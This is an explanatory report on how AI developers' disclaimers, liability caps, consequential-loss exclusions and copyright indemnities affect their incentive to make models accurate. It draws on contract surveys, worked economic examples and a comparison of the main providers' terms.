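# How liability disclaimers and indemnities affect AI developers' incentives to make models reliable

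## What the clauses do and how they reach a developer's decisions

Developers, the companies that train large AI models, supply them to the public and to businesses under standard written contracts. Some of what the models produce is false but reads as fact. These errors, often called hallucinations, range from a misdated event to an invented precedent in a court filing. The contract determines whether the developer or the user who relied on the answer bears the resulting loss, and standard contracts usually leave it with the user. Several developers nonetheless promise to defend their business customers, and to pay, if someone sues over copyright in the model's output.

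Economists have studied similar arrangements for cars, drugs and power tools for decades, in work on warranties and product liability. Their central question, which also applies to AI, is whether a seller who can refuse to pay for failures still has enough reason to prevent them. The answer depends on what the clauses cover and on how else failures cost the seller money.

### The six clauses

A warranty is a contractual promise about quality, with a remedy if the promise fails. For example, a developer could promise that its model will read invoice totals correctly 99 times in 100, with a refund of the month's fee whenever the model falls short. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) lists the kinds of warranty that exist under the Uniform Commercial Code, the US model statute on sales of goods. They are express warranties, which the seller states, and implied warranties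 of merchantability (the goods do the ordinary job of their kind) and of fitness (they suit a particular purpose the seller knew about), which arise without anyone writing them down.

A disclaimer is a clause stating that the developer gives no warranty, or accepts no liability, for something such as accuracy. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its Claude models, Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to make the contract and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules. It disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate, complete or free of error. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and warn its own users to check factual claims independently. Vorys' *Key Contract Terms and Conditions for AI Products and Services Part 2*, a law firm's guide written mainly for customers, likewise describes a broad disclaimer paired with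 the customer's acknowledgement that it will validate output before relying on it.

A liability cap limits the damages a developer can owe. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual ChatGPT users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, set the cap at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the preceding 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone using the free version who loses $5,000 by following a false answer about taxes could therefore recover at most $100, to the extent the law allows the cap.

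An exclusion of consequential loss removes the developer's liability for knock-on losses of any size, such as lost profits, contracts and goodwill. A shop that orders too much stock because a model misread its sales data could not claim the profit it lost.

Contracts often combine caps with exclusions. Anthropic's contract for businesses does this, and its cap is the fees of the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $50,000 a year might lose $1 million because of a false output. If the million is lost profit, the exclusion prevents the firm from recovering any of it. If it is a direct loss, the firm can recover at most $50,000, or 5%, and only if the developer broke a promise or legal duty that the disclaimer did not remove.

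A copyright indemnity is a developer's promise to defend a customer, and pay, if a third party claims that the model or its output infringes copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated November 2026) include this promise for businesses that connect their own software to its models. If a publisher sues one of them over a passage the model wrote, OpenAI takes on the claim, subject to a list of exceptions. Anthropic makes a similar promise for paid use and extends it to the data on which it trained the model. The contract caps Anthropic's liability to a customer for a false answer at a year's fees, but the cap does not apply to the copyright indemnity.

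Under a user indemnity, the user instead agrees to pay the developer's losses from claims linked to the user's conduct or content. If an advertising agency uploads a photograph it has no right to use, and the photographer sues the developer, the agency pays. Under OpenAI's public terms, businesses and organisations give this indemnity but individuals do not. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found user indemnities in nearly all the terms they surveyed. Users typically promise not to infringe copyright, and a user who breaks that promise, even unknowingly, may have to compensate the developer. Newman and Sawicki call such users "copyright crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

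### People outside the contract

A contract binds only those who agree to it. OpenAI's published terms are an agreement between the company and the user, so they cannot take away the rights of a third party who is harmed by a model's output but has no contract with OpenAI.

In two disputes of 2026, the claimants are in roughly this position, as subjects of false AI output rather than customers who relied on it. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation over false statements by its AI. Google lost its bid to escape the case in July, according to *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026), but that decision does not settle whether Google owes anything. A German court had already held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, as *German court holds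 Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported in June. The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the decision, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

A third party who isn't bound by the disclaimer still needs a valid legal claim. The contract also affects who bears some third-party losses. For example, a patient injured because a physician relied on a false output may sue the physician. The patient never agreed to the developer's terms, but the physician did, so the disclaimer and the cap apply if the physician asks the developer to reimburse the damages.

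### Three routes from an error to the developer's accounts

Errors can cost a developer money through damages, lost sales or lower prices, and regulation. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes these three pressures for consumer products generally. Disclaimers, caps and exclusions directly limit only damages, mainly those that users could claim. A developer whose contract rules out every user claim can still lose customers or face a regulator.

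Buyers can punish failure severely. The market share of Tylenol, a painkiller, fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Buyers can also reward quality. Polinsky and Shavell cite Volvo, which has charged a premium for its cars, apparently because of their crash-test results and safety features. But sales respond weakly when buyers are unlikely to notice losses because they are small, rare, hard to trace to the product, delayed by years, or concealed. Sales also respond weakly when the victims aren't customers. For example, fishermen whose waters an oil spill has ruined cannot punish the oil company by buying less from it.

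A developer's contract with its users does not bind regulators, who oversee developers partly through data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, requires personal data to be accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that the UK's data-protection authority has considered what this accuracy principle means for the outputs of generative models, and that its Swedish counterpart treats the principle as a practical tool against hallucination.

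The routes also affect one another. A lawsuit can alert buyers and regulators to a defect they would otherwise have missed, so liability may deter a seller more than the damages alone would. If buyers or regulators have already led a seller to take a precaution, liability for failing to take it adds no further incentive. Polinsky and Shavell therefore measure the safety benefit of liability by what it adds to pressure from buyers and regulators.

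### A worked example

Suppose a model's errors cause $10 million of harm a year, and the developer could prevent them by spending $8 million a year. Society as a whole would gain $2 million a year from that spending.

A developer that pays for all the harm will make the investment, because it comes out $2 million ahead. Now let the contract leave the developer with 5% of the harm and its customers with the other 95%. Preventing the errors saves the developer only $0.5 million in damages, and on that count alone it will not spend the $8 million. In general the developer invests when

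*sH + R + F > C*

where *H* is the yearly harm, *s* the share of it that the developer pays, *R* the extra revenue that a better model earns, *F* the regulatory costs that the developer avoids, and *C* the cost of the improvement. With *R* and *F* at zero, the developer's share has to exceed 80% before it invests. With a share of 5%, the other two terms have to supply more than $7.5 million.

Customers might pay the developer enough to make the investment worthwhile. They bear $9.5 million of harm, so the improved model is worth up to $9.5 million a year more to them. Any total price increase between $7.5 million and $9.5 million leaves both sides better off, so the developer invests despite the disclaimer. In Polinsky and Shavell's chainsaw example, buyers who understand that a $25 guard will spare them $100 in accident losses will gladly pay for the guard, so the manufacturer will fit it.

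This solution works only if buyers can judge the model's accuracy before they pay. If they cannot tell the improved model from the old one, a rival can advertise the same reliability without spending the $8 million, and customers have no reason to pay extra. The harm must also fall on customers. If $4 million of the $9.5 million falls on third parties who never recover anything, customers will pay at most $5.5 million more. Adding the $0.5 million saved in damages brings the developer's gain to $6 million, less than the $8 million cost.

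Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the cost. The developer with the 5% share is an example when its customers cannot observe accuracy, because it keeps the $8 million and leaves them with the $9.5 million loss.

Customers can be careless too. Suppose instead that the developer's $8 million investment prevents only $9 million of the harm, and the last $1 million comes from errors that only customers can catch, with checks that cost them $0.2 million. If the developer compensates every loss, customers gain nothing from checking and will skip it. If customers bear 95% of every loss, they will check, but the developer will not invest. No intermediate split works either, because the developer must bear more than eight-ninths of the harm (about 89%) for the investment to pay, customers must bear more than 20% for checking to pay, and the two shares cannot total more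 than 100%.

This problem is called double moral hazard. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, say it arises when buyers cannot readily observe the quality built into a product and sellers cannot observe how carefully buyers use it. The best warranty in their model balances the seller's incentive to build in quality against the buyer's incentive to take care. Their earlier model, in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985), helps to explain why warranties usually cover only part of a buyer's loss. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, have since built a formal model of the AI case, in which only the developer sees how much it spends on accuracy and an expert can verify an answer at a cost.

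A developer that offers generous terms may also face adverse selection, the tendency of such terms to attract the customers who are most costly to serve. Suppose the original $10 million in losses is spread over 1,000 customers. Nine hundred use the model for light drafting and lose $2,000 each, while the other hundred use it for high-stakes work and lose $82,000 each. The average loss is $10,000, so the developer offers full compensation for an extra $10,000 a year. The light users would be paying $10,000 to cover a $2,000 loss, so they leave for a rival with a disclaimer and a lower price. Each of the hundred who stay costs the developer $72,000 more than they pay for the cover. Hua and Spier observe that buyers who have accidents more often also collect damages more often, which lowers the effective price they pay, so compensation subsidizes the heaviest claimants.

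### What the money buys

The example treats "errors" as one thing, but a developer can spend on truthfulness, general error reduction or avoiding infringement, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

Truthfulness here means that a model does not present false claims as fact. General error reduction also covers code that crashes, instructions the model misreads and questions it fails to answer. A model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, while another answers 75 correctly and 5 wrongly and declines the other 20. The first gives more correct answers, but the second gives only a quarter as many false ones. *Beyond Accuracy* finds that OpenAI, when announcing new models, frequently highlights accuracy as a proxy for lower hallucination rates.

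Copyright infringement has little to do with whether a model's output is true. A model may infringe by reproducing an accurate, copyrighted encyclopedia entry word for word, and it may invent a court case without copying anyone. Preventing infringement therefore takes different precautions from preventing false output. A developer worried about copyright can license its training data, remove protected works from it, or block outputs that match them. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a standard of copyright protection for generative models and notes that a developer under this standard could trade off its exposure to copyright penalties against the effort of cleaning its data.

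In the worked example, a copyright indemnity that costs the developer $3 million a year in claims gives it no additional reason to spend $8 million on reducing false output, unless some of that spending also reduces infringement.

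## What AI terms of service disclaim

The share of the harm that a developer pays for, *s* in the inequality above, depends first on the wording of its terms. Newman and Sawicki found that 84 of 86 generative AI products exclude or limit warranties in their public terms, while the caps on damages vary in form and size.

### A survey of 86 products

The two law professors began in late 2024 with two lists. One was a ranking of the fifty most visited generative AI websites by a16z, a venture capital firm, and the other came from a technology law firm whose clients wanted to track certain products. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them coded each product's terms by hand, and Newman and Sawicki resolved the disagreements. These are the results that bear most on false output:

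| Clause | Products, out of 86 | Effect on a claim over a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 (97.7%) | Removes the claim that the developer broke a promise about quality |
| Excludes categories of damages | 83 (96.5%) | Removes knock-on losses such as lost profit |
| User indemnity | 75 (87.2%) | Makes the user pay if an outsider sues the developer |
| Voids negligence claims | 73 (84.9%) | Removes the claim that the developer was careless |
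| Fixes or caps damages | 72 (83.7%) | Limits whatever the user can still recover |
| Merger clause | 58 (67.4%) | Keeps earlier statements, such as advertising, out of the contract |
| Arbitration | 47 (54.7%) | Sends most disputes to a private arbitrator |
| Class-action waiver | 44 (51.2%) | Stops users from combining small claims |

The loss of negligence claims may affect developers' incentives more than the loss of warranties. A warranty claim succeeds when the product falls short of a promise, however careful the seller was, but a negligence claim succeeds only if the seller took less than reasonable care. The threat of a negligence claim therefore gives a developer a reason to test its model properly, because it could use that testing in its defense. Some clauses have the user "assume the risk" of using the product. Others disclaim all liability for its use, which seems to go further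 than any clause described in earlier studies of online terms. It is not yet clear whether courts will enforce these clauses.

OpenAI's public terms include a merger clause, which declares the written terms to be the whole agreement. If a developer with such a clause advertises that its new model makes 40% fewer errors, and a customer finds that it doesn't, the customer will struggle to use the advertisement as a contractual promise, because US courts generally enforce merger clauses.

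Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers are less common in AI terms of service than elsewhere online. Newman and Sawicki compare their figures with Andrea Boyack's earlier survey of other sectors, in which each clause appeared in about two-thirds of online terms.

Of the 72 products that fix or cap damages, 24 limit them to what the user has paid, which is zero for someone on a free plan. Another 41 combine the user's payments with a fixed sum, and seven use a fixed sum alone, between $50 and $500. Newman and Sawicki suggest that the combination may be popular because drafters worry that a cap of $0 would be unenforceable. Adobe, for example, caps its liability for Firefly, an image generator, at $100 or three months' payments, whichever is greater, while OpenAI counts twelve months' payments. A user who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $100 from Adobe and $240 from OpenAI.

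The user indemnities are broad. In 60 of the 75, any use of the service can trigger the user's obligation to pay. Only ten mention AI output specifically, but a clause covering any use would often apply when a user passes on a false answer. Only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot indemnify users if output infringes copyright. Developers usually make that promise only in business contracts, most of which are outside the sample.

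Newman and Sawicki studied only firms that rely mainly on public terms. They left out enterprise products such as IBM Watson and DataRobot, whose makers depend heavily on private documents, and the AI cloud platforms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what a bank or a hospital chain can negotiate. They also give a small photo editor the same weight as ChatGPT, and they measure how common a clause is but not how broad. Negotiated contracts still seem to start from similar terms, judging by the broad disclaimer in the Vorys guide.

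### Free and paid accounts

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat from the standpoint of a customer in the European Union. It covers 21 documents, using copies archived on 6 November 2025. Two annotators worked through a list of 59 questions for each service. The documents were not easy to read even for the annotators. In 57 cases only one of the two reported a piece of information, and in another 29 they gave different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms then settled each case with them.

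All six developers disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability. The same terms covered free and paid accounts, so paying customers got no promise of accurate answers either. A developer can still charge more for a model that customers believe is better, but customers who are wrong about that have no contractual remedy for inaccuracy alone.

All six developers also reserved the right to change the service without notice. A buyer who tests a model for a month and finds it reliable has no guarantee that the service will use the same model the next month. This limits how much even careful buyers can learn from experience.

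None of the developers' terms defined what the service does. This helps the developer in a dispute, since it is hard to show that a product failed to do something nobody specified. Advertising might fill the gap. EU consumer law considers advertised uses as part of what leads people to buy, though Pandit and colleagues note that it is unsettled how the law applies to generative AI. Most of the disclaimers, with the exception of DeepSeek's, applied only as far as the law allows.

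Pandit and colleagues object that the terms make users responsible for outputs they cannot control. Users do not see how the model works, and the developers give them no guidance on how to meet this responsibility. The objection is stronger for errors that users cannot easily check. Few users can tell whether a generated picture closely resembles a protected one, but most can look up a date or a phone number. Checking a long technical answer may take as much expertise as writing it.

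### What OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google tell users

OpenAI says in its current public terms, effective 1 January 2026, that it is constantly working to make its services more accurate. It also warns that machine learning is probabilistic and that output may misdescribe real people, places or facts. Users must evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They agree that they use output at their "sole risk" and will not treat it as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice.

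The terms also ban some uses. Users may not rely on output about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as decisions about credit, hiring, housing or medicine. A landlord who turns away a tenant because ChatGPT wrongly reported an eviction has broken the contract. The ban prevents some harm to third parties if users obey it, and it shifts blame to users who ignore it. It probably costs the developer much less than making the model more reliable about people.

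OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare for clinical work, but under its service terms, customers should always verify the product's information and use independent professional judgment, rather than rely primarily or solely on the output, when they make decisions about a patient. OpenAI also tells them not to use the product to analyze medical images.

In its Copilot Terms of Use, effective 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) warns that responses can seem convincing but be incomplete or inaccurate, and says users should check them before deciding or acting. Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind about Copilot. The Copilot terms contain no liability cap of their own, but users also agree to the Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for the company's consumer products.

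Microsoft's user indemnity requires private users as well as businesses to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use of Copilot, including responses they publish. OpenAI's indemnity applies only to businesses and organisations. If a blogger posts a Copilot answer that falsely accuses a restaurant of failing a hygiene inspection, and the restaurant sues Microsoft, the blogger owes Microsoft its losses and legal fees. If the answer had come from a personal ChatGPT account and the restaurant had sued OpenAI, the blogger would owe OpenAI nothing under its indemnity.

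Microsoft also makes users solely responsible for the results when they ask Copilot to carry out tasks. A user can check a written answer before acting on it, but checking is much less useful once the software has booked the wrong flight. The duty to check therefore protects users less as models take more actions themselves.

The consumer terms for Claude and Gemini follow the same pattern. In the version Newman and Sawicki collected in early 2025, Anthropic told users that using Claude was "solely at your own risk". In the later study of six developers, Pandit and colleagues found that only Google's disclaimer did not describe the service as provided "as is", but they found no assurance of accuracy from Google either.

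Business terms such as Anthropic's offer little more protection on accuracy than consumer terms. When liability is capped at a year's fees, a business customer usually has more protection than a private user only because it pays more. A small firm that signs up under OpenAI's public terms has the same cap as a private user.

Any comparison of wording also goes out of date quickly. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions between May and November 2026 to the wording in its business terms on responsible use of its AI services. The latest, on 15 November, clarified the terms for output. Of the 86 products in the earlier survey, 83 had terms that one side could change without the other's consent. OpenAI gives private users at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, and those who disagree must stop using the service.

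### Microsoft's "entertainment purposes" clause

The October 2025 version of Microsoft's Copilot terms includes the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only," next to a warning not to rely on Copilot for important advice. The sentence attracted wide attention in April 2026. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the clause applied to consumer Copilot and not to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version.

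Microsoft soon said that Copilot was meant for all uses, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). It also confirmed that the terms needed an update, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has since removed the sentence. In August the company began combining its consumer and business apps (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18*, 2026). Its support page for the new app still places personal accounts under the Copilot Terms of Use and the Services Agreement. A new Services Agreement took effect on 30 September. Microsoft's summary of the most notable changes (2026) lists a renamed Copilot section and a different arbitration provider, but no changes to warranties or liability.

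Removing the sentence would probably change little by itself, because the separate disclaimer of all warranties would remain. But the sentence could matter in a dispute about what Copilot is for. A company that has labelled its product entertainment can respond to a claim under the implied warranty of fitness by arguing that it had no serious purpose in mind. Microsoft's statement that Copilot is meant for all uses makes that argument harder.

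### One false answer, two claimants

Suppose a model wrongly tells two users that they can demolish a garage without a permit, and the city fines each $20,000. One is a homeowner who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT under OpenAI's public terms. The other is a property company that pays $60,000 a year under a business contract that caps liability at 12 months' fees, as Anthropic's does.

If a court or arbitrator upholds the disclaimers in full, both claimants will probably recover nothing. Otherwise, they still have to show that the fine is a direct loss, since both contracts exclude consequential losses. If they succeed, the caps limit what they can recover. The table shows the maximum for each, with two other ChatGPT users for comparison.

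| Claimant | Fees paid in the past year | Maximum recovery | Share of the $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner on the free plan | $0 | $100 | 0.5% |
| Homeowner paying $20 a month | $240 | $240 | 1.2% |
| Small landlord business on the same $20 plan | $240 | $240 | 1.2% |
| Property company with a business contract | $60,000 | $20,000 | 100% |

The property company could in principle recover the whole fine, but only because its annual bill happens to exceed it. If the fine were $500,000, the company could recover at most 12% of it, and the paying homeowner about 0.05%. The developer loses at most a year's revenue from the customer, however much the error cost.

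The small landlord business is in the weakest position because it is subject to the same liability cap as the homeowner and must also indemnify OpenAI. If the demolition damages a neighbour's wall and the neighbour sues OpenAI over the bad advice, the business has to cover OpenAI's costs.

These caps especially weaken the incentive to prevent severe errors, because a developer that looked only at damages would have no reason to work harder to prevent them than to prevent moderate ones. OpenAI may owe the paying homeowner no more for an answer that causes a $20,000 loss than for one that causes a $240 loss. Because the cap applies to OpenAI's total liability under the terms, a second false answer soon afterwards may add nothing to the damages.

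Developers may not pay even for losses below the cap. Under OpenAI's terms, users must take most disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can use small claims court instead, but they give up class actions. If at least 25 people file similar claims through the same lawyers within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them in batches of up to 50, which lowers the cost of each claim somewhat. If one false answer cost 100,000 subscribers $200 each, the losses would total $20 million, but many subscribers would decide that $200 wasn't worth the trouble of filing a claim. If 1,000 of them filed claims and recovered their full losses, OpenAI would pay $200,000, or 1% of the harm.

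## What the copyright indemnities promise

Copyright indemnities are often exempt from the caps that apply to claims over false answers. Developers introduced most of them in 2023, when customers had started to worry that generated text, code or images could get them sued. The indemnities differ in which customers qualify, how much the developer will pay and which customer actions void the protection.

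### How the promises spread

Software companies often defend their customers against infringement claims, because the seller is usually responsible for the problem and best placed to fight the case. In February 2024 the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained why many AI developers hesitated to do the same. Copyright owners were already suing over training data. Users could ask a model for infringing material, and filters would not catch every request. People also use general-purpose models in ways their developers don't foresee.

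Customers still wanted the indemnities. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, reportedly began rejecting games with AI-generated content in 2023 because of infringement concerns. PYMNTS's *Big Techs’ AI Legal Protections*, which summarizes a Financial Times analysis, quotes an intellectual property attorney who said people would not buy without the promises.

According to the law firm Proskauer, Microsoft's coding platform GitHub agreed in June 2022 to indemnify users of its coding assistant, Copilot, but only if they used a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Adobe followed in June 2023 with Firefly, its image generator, and the picture library Shutterstock in July. On 7 September Microsoft extended the promise to its other paid Copilots, including the one in Word and Excel. IBM made a similar promise on 28 September, and Google did so in October. OpenAI then offered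 its "Copyright Shield" to ChatGPT Enterprise customers and to businesses that connect their own software to its models, but not to people on the free or Plus plans.

On 15 November Microsoft extended its copyright indemnity to customers of Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models for use in other software. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed with its own promise around Thanksgiving, according to the technology news site The Stack. Anthropic announced its indemnity on 19 December, to take effect at the start of 2024, according to Proskauer.

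In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Microsoft executives Smith and Nowbar gave three reasons for the commitment. Microsoft charges for its Copilots, so it should take responsibility for legal trouble that comes from using them. It also wanted to answer authors' concerns itself rather than leave them to customers, and it had built filters that make infringing output less likely. Adobe protected itself differently, by training Firefly on stock images it already held the rights to, along with openly licensed and public-domain pictures, as Fast Company Middle East reported. This reduced Adobe's risk before it trained the model, while Microsoft's announcement relied on controlling the output.

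### Who gets the promise

The promises go mainly to paying business customers, such as those under Anthropic's commercial terms. OpenAI covers businesses that connect directly to its models and customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. Its clause on output does not name ChatGPT Business, another plan for organisations, although the same part of the terms sets rules for that plan. OpenAI also excludes features still in testing and Prompt-to-Voice, which makes synthetic voices from written descriptions.

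Google's indemnity applies to a published list of services. Google Cloud's list includes Gemini and Google's image and video models, but only in versions released for general use. An undated copy of the clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* also requires the customer to have paid for the use rather than relying on free credits. Under that version, a start-up that builds its first product on Google's promotional credits would have no cover for that output.

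AWS publishes a list too, and excludes the free versions of its coding tools Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. The list can grow during a contract. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online terms, recorded the addition in August of two AWS agents, one for software operations and one for security. Adobe (2026) offers companies the indemnity through two Creative Cloud plans, and covers an image only after the user has exported it in one of the listed ways.

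Customers who use one company's model through another company's platform can easily misjudge whether they are indemnified, and by whom. The Financial Times analysis found in January 2024 that the indemnities from Microsoft, Amazon and Google covered only models that those firms had developed or overseen. In its May 2026 terms, AWS still classes other companies' models on Bedrock, its marketplace for models, as "Third-Party Content", and none of them is on its list of indemnified services. A bank that switches from Amazon's Nova to another developer's model on Bedrock could therefore lose AWS's indemnity while still buying from AWS, and would have to check what the other developer offers. Customers of a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, are subject to Anthropic's commercial terms, so they would look to Anthropic for an indemnity.

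### Training data, output and caps

A copyright owner might complain that a developer copied their work to train a model, or that the model reproduced part of it. The first complaint is usually against the developer. But in late 2023 Kate Downing, an attorney whom The Stack interviewed, wrote that courts might treat the model as a derivative work of its training data, or treat all of its output as infringing. Customers could then face claims even if nothing they published resembled the original works.

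Google addressed both complaints at the start, with one indemnity for the training data behind all its services and another for the output of listed products (Suggs and Venables, *Shared fate*, 2023). Anthropic also names both training data and output. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* expressly mentioned training data, but OpenAI dropped those words from its May 2025 services agreement, which covers claims that its "Services" infringe. That may still include training, but a customer would have to argue that it does. AWS's generative AI clause and Adobe's Firefly clause concern output.

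Microsoft covers claims about output through a clause that extends its duty to defend the customer under their volume licensing agreement, the general contract under which organisations buy its products. The clause also suspends the customer's duty to defend Microsoft against such claims. It sets no cap, so any limit would have to come from the general contract. Smith and Nowbar said in 2023 that Microsoft would pay the full amount of adverse judgments and settlements.

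AWS, like Anthropic, exempts its indemnity from any liability cap. OpenAI did the same in its May 2025 agreement, which also barred it from materially weakening the indemnity without the customer's written consent. The consent requirement is unusual, because nearly all public terms in the industry let one party change them. The agreement is now dated 1 January 2026 and still caps OpenAI's general liability at 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas.

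Adobe is the exception, limiting its total liability to $10,000 for each Firefly output or claim. If a photographer won $100,000 from an advertising agency over one generated picture, Adobe would owe at most $10,000, and defense costs might use up some of that. The separate license for Adobe Express with Firefly, in Adobe's *PSLT* (2024), also covers patent claims and sets no cap of its own.

### What removes cover

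The table shows which contracts list four common exclusions. Adobe's column refers to its Creative Cloud terms.

| Event | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer switches off or ignores filters | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not listed | Excluded | Not listed |
| Customer modifies the output | Excluded if the customer should know the result is likely to infringe | Not listed | Excluded | Excluded | Not listed | Excluded |
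| Customer should have known the output infringed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not listed |
| Claim concerns a trademark | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |

The exclusion for knowing infringement usually also covers infringement the customer *should* have known about. A marketing assistant who publishes a generated paragraph has little way of telling whether it closely follows a magazine article. Downing objected that the standard requires a lawyer's judgment from people who aren't lawyers. "You want a lawyer to review every single piece of generated output?" she asked. A court might find that an ordinary employee could not have known, which would preserve the indemnity, but the customer won't find out until there is a dispute.

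Small differences in wording could decide cases about edited text. Anthropic withdraws cover only "to the extent" that a claim arises from the customer's changes. OpenAI withdraws it "where" the customer modified the output or combined it with other products. Under a literal reading, a company that corrects one comma in a copied article loses OpenAI's protection, even though the comma had nothing to do with the infringement. An arbitrator might well refuse to read the clause that way. AWS doesn't mention edited output, but it excludes claims that would not have arisen if the customer hadn't fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the customer's own data).

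GitHub's terms had a similar problem in early 2024. Its general contract promised a defense only for products the customer had not modified or combined with anything else, but programmers accept Copilot's suggestions in order to combine them with their own code. The specific terms for Copilot did extend the defense to suggestions. Downing said the mismatch was bad drafting, unless GitHub had meant to be ambiguous.

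Most of the contracts exclude trademark claims that arise when a customer uses output in trade. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a customer generating a marketing logo that resembles an existing one. Adobe covers trademarks, publicity rights and privacy, but excludes claims arising from the context in which the customer uses the picture. Trademark disputes often depend on context, such as whether shoppers would confuse two brands, so Adobe's extra cover may protect customers less than it appears to.

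Some contracts also end cover after a warning. Google's clause does not cover a customer's continued use of a disputed passage after the rights holder complains, even if the customer believes the complaint is mistaken. Adobe withdraws cover if the customer continues after Adobe tells it to stop. Adobe's terms for its marketing software add exclusions for disabled filters and for infringement that the customer should have recognized.

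### Microsoft's required mitigations

Microsoft's indemnity depends the most on technical work by the customer. If someone sues over an output, Microsoft's contract covers the customer only if they have met the requirements in *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. These requirements apply to Azure OpenAI and other products whose safety settings the customer can change, but not to Copilots with fixed settings.

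A newspaper that uses Azure OpenAI to build a tool for drafting articles must first include a metaprompt telling the model not to infringe copyright. A metaprompt is a standing instruction that the model receives with each user's request. Microsoft supplies sample wording.

The newspaper must then test its tool for copied material, either through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the tool reproduce protected text, or through systematic measurement over many requests. If it finds "significant ongoing reproduction", it must address the problem. It must also keep a report of the results and its response, and give the report to Microsoft if it faces a claim. Microsoft does not define "significant", so a newspaper that finds two copied passages in 1,000 drafts cannot be sure whether it has to act.

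Because the tool generates open-ended text, the newspaper must also use two filters. One must block protected text, and the other, called Prompt Shield, must block jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. If an engineer sets the first filter only to flag protected text, because blocked drafts annoy the reporters, the newspaper no longer meets the indemnity's conditions, however thoroughly it has tested the tool.

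The rules for computer code are looser. The customer may set the filter to label matching code instead of blocking it, provided the customer complies with any license cited in the label. Many licenses permit reuse on conditions, so the customer can often keep the code lawfully. GitHub has had its own version of this rule since November 2023, and none of Microsoft's other mitigations applies there. Image generation needs no filter beyond the general requirements.

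In May 2024 Microsoft added a rule for customers who run the filter asynchronously, which lets output reach the user before the check has finished. If the filter later flags text, Microsoft does not cover that text, and it covers flagged code only if the customer complies with the cited license. Customers who choose the faster setting can therefore lose protection for the passages most likely to lead to copyright claims.

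Microsoft gives customers six months to adopt new mitigations for existing products, but mitigations for new products or uses can take effect at launch. A customer that asks Microsoft to take on a claim must show that it met all the requirements. In practice, somebody at the newspaper has to watch the page for changes and keep proof of the settings in use on the day the tool wrote the disputed article.

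By early 2024, people who worked on the developers' products had told The Stack that customers would lose cover only if they deliberately worked around the filters. That may be true of a Copilot with fixed settings, but Azure OpenAI customers must make sure that the right filters are on and in the right mode, so a careless engineer could forfeit the cover by accident. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, complained that developers reveal little about how well the filters work and are "grading their own homework".

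None of the required mitigations would stop the newspaper's tool from inventing a quotation.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a garden-supply company pays Anthropic $20,000 a year and uses Claude to write plant guides for its website. A publisher finds several pages of its handbook repeated in one guide and sues the company for $200,000.

A customer must first notify Anthropic promptly of the claim. Late notice releases Anthropic from its promise only if the delay seriously damages the defense. AWS's terms are stricter, making prompt written notice a condition of cover and requiring customers to keep enough records to show that they qualify. A company that deletes its prompts every month might struggle to show this.

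Anthropic then takes control of the case, picking the lawyers, setting the strategy and negotiating with the publisher, while the company cooperates. The company can reject a settlement that would require it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation, such as sending every future guide to the publisher for approval.

Both sides also need to establish how the pages got into the guide. If an employee pasted the handbook into Claude and asked for a light rewrite, the claim arises from the company's input and Anthropic owes nothing. Anthropic also owes nothing if an editor added the copied pages by hand after Claude had finished. If the editor only changed the headline, the company should still be covered under the "to the extent" wording. And if a colleague had pointed out the resemblance before publication, Anthropic could argue that the company knew, or should have known, that it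 was infringing.

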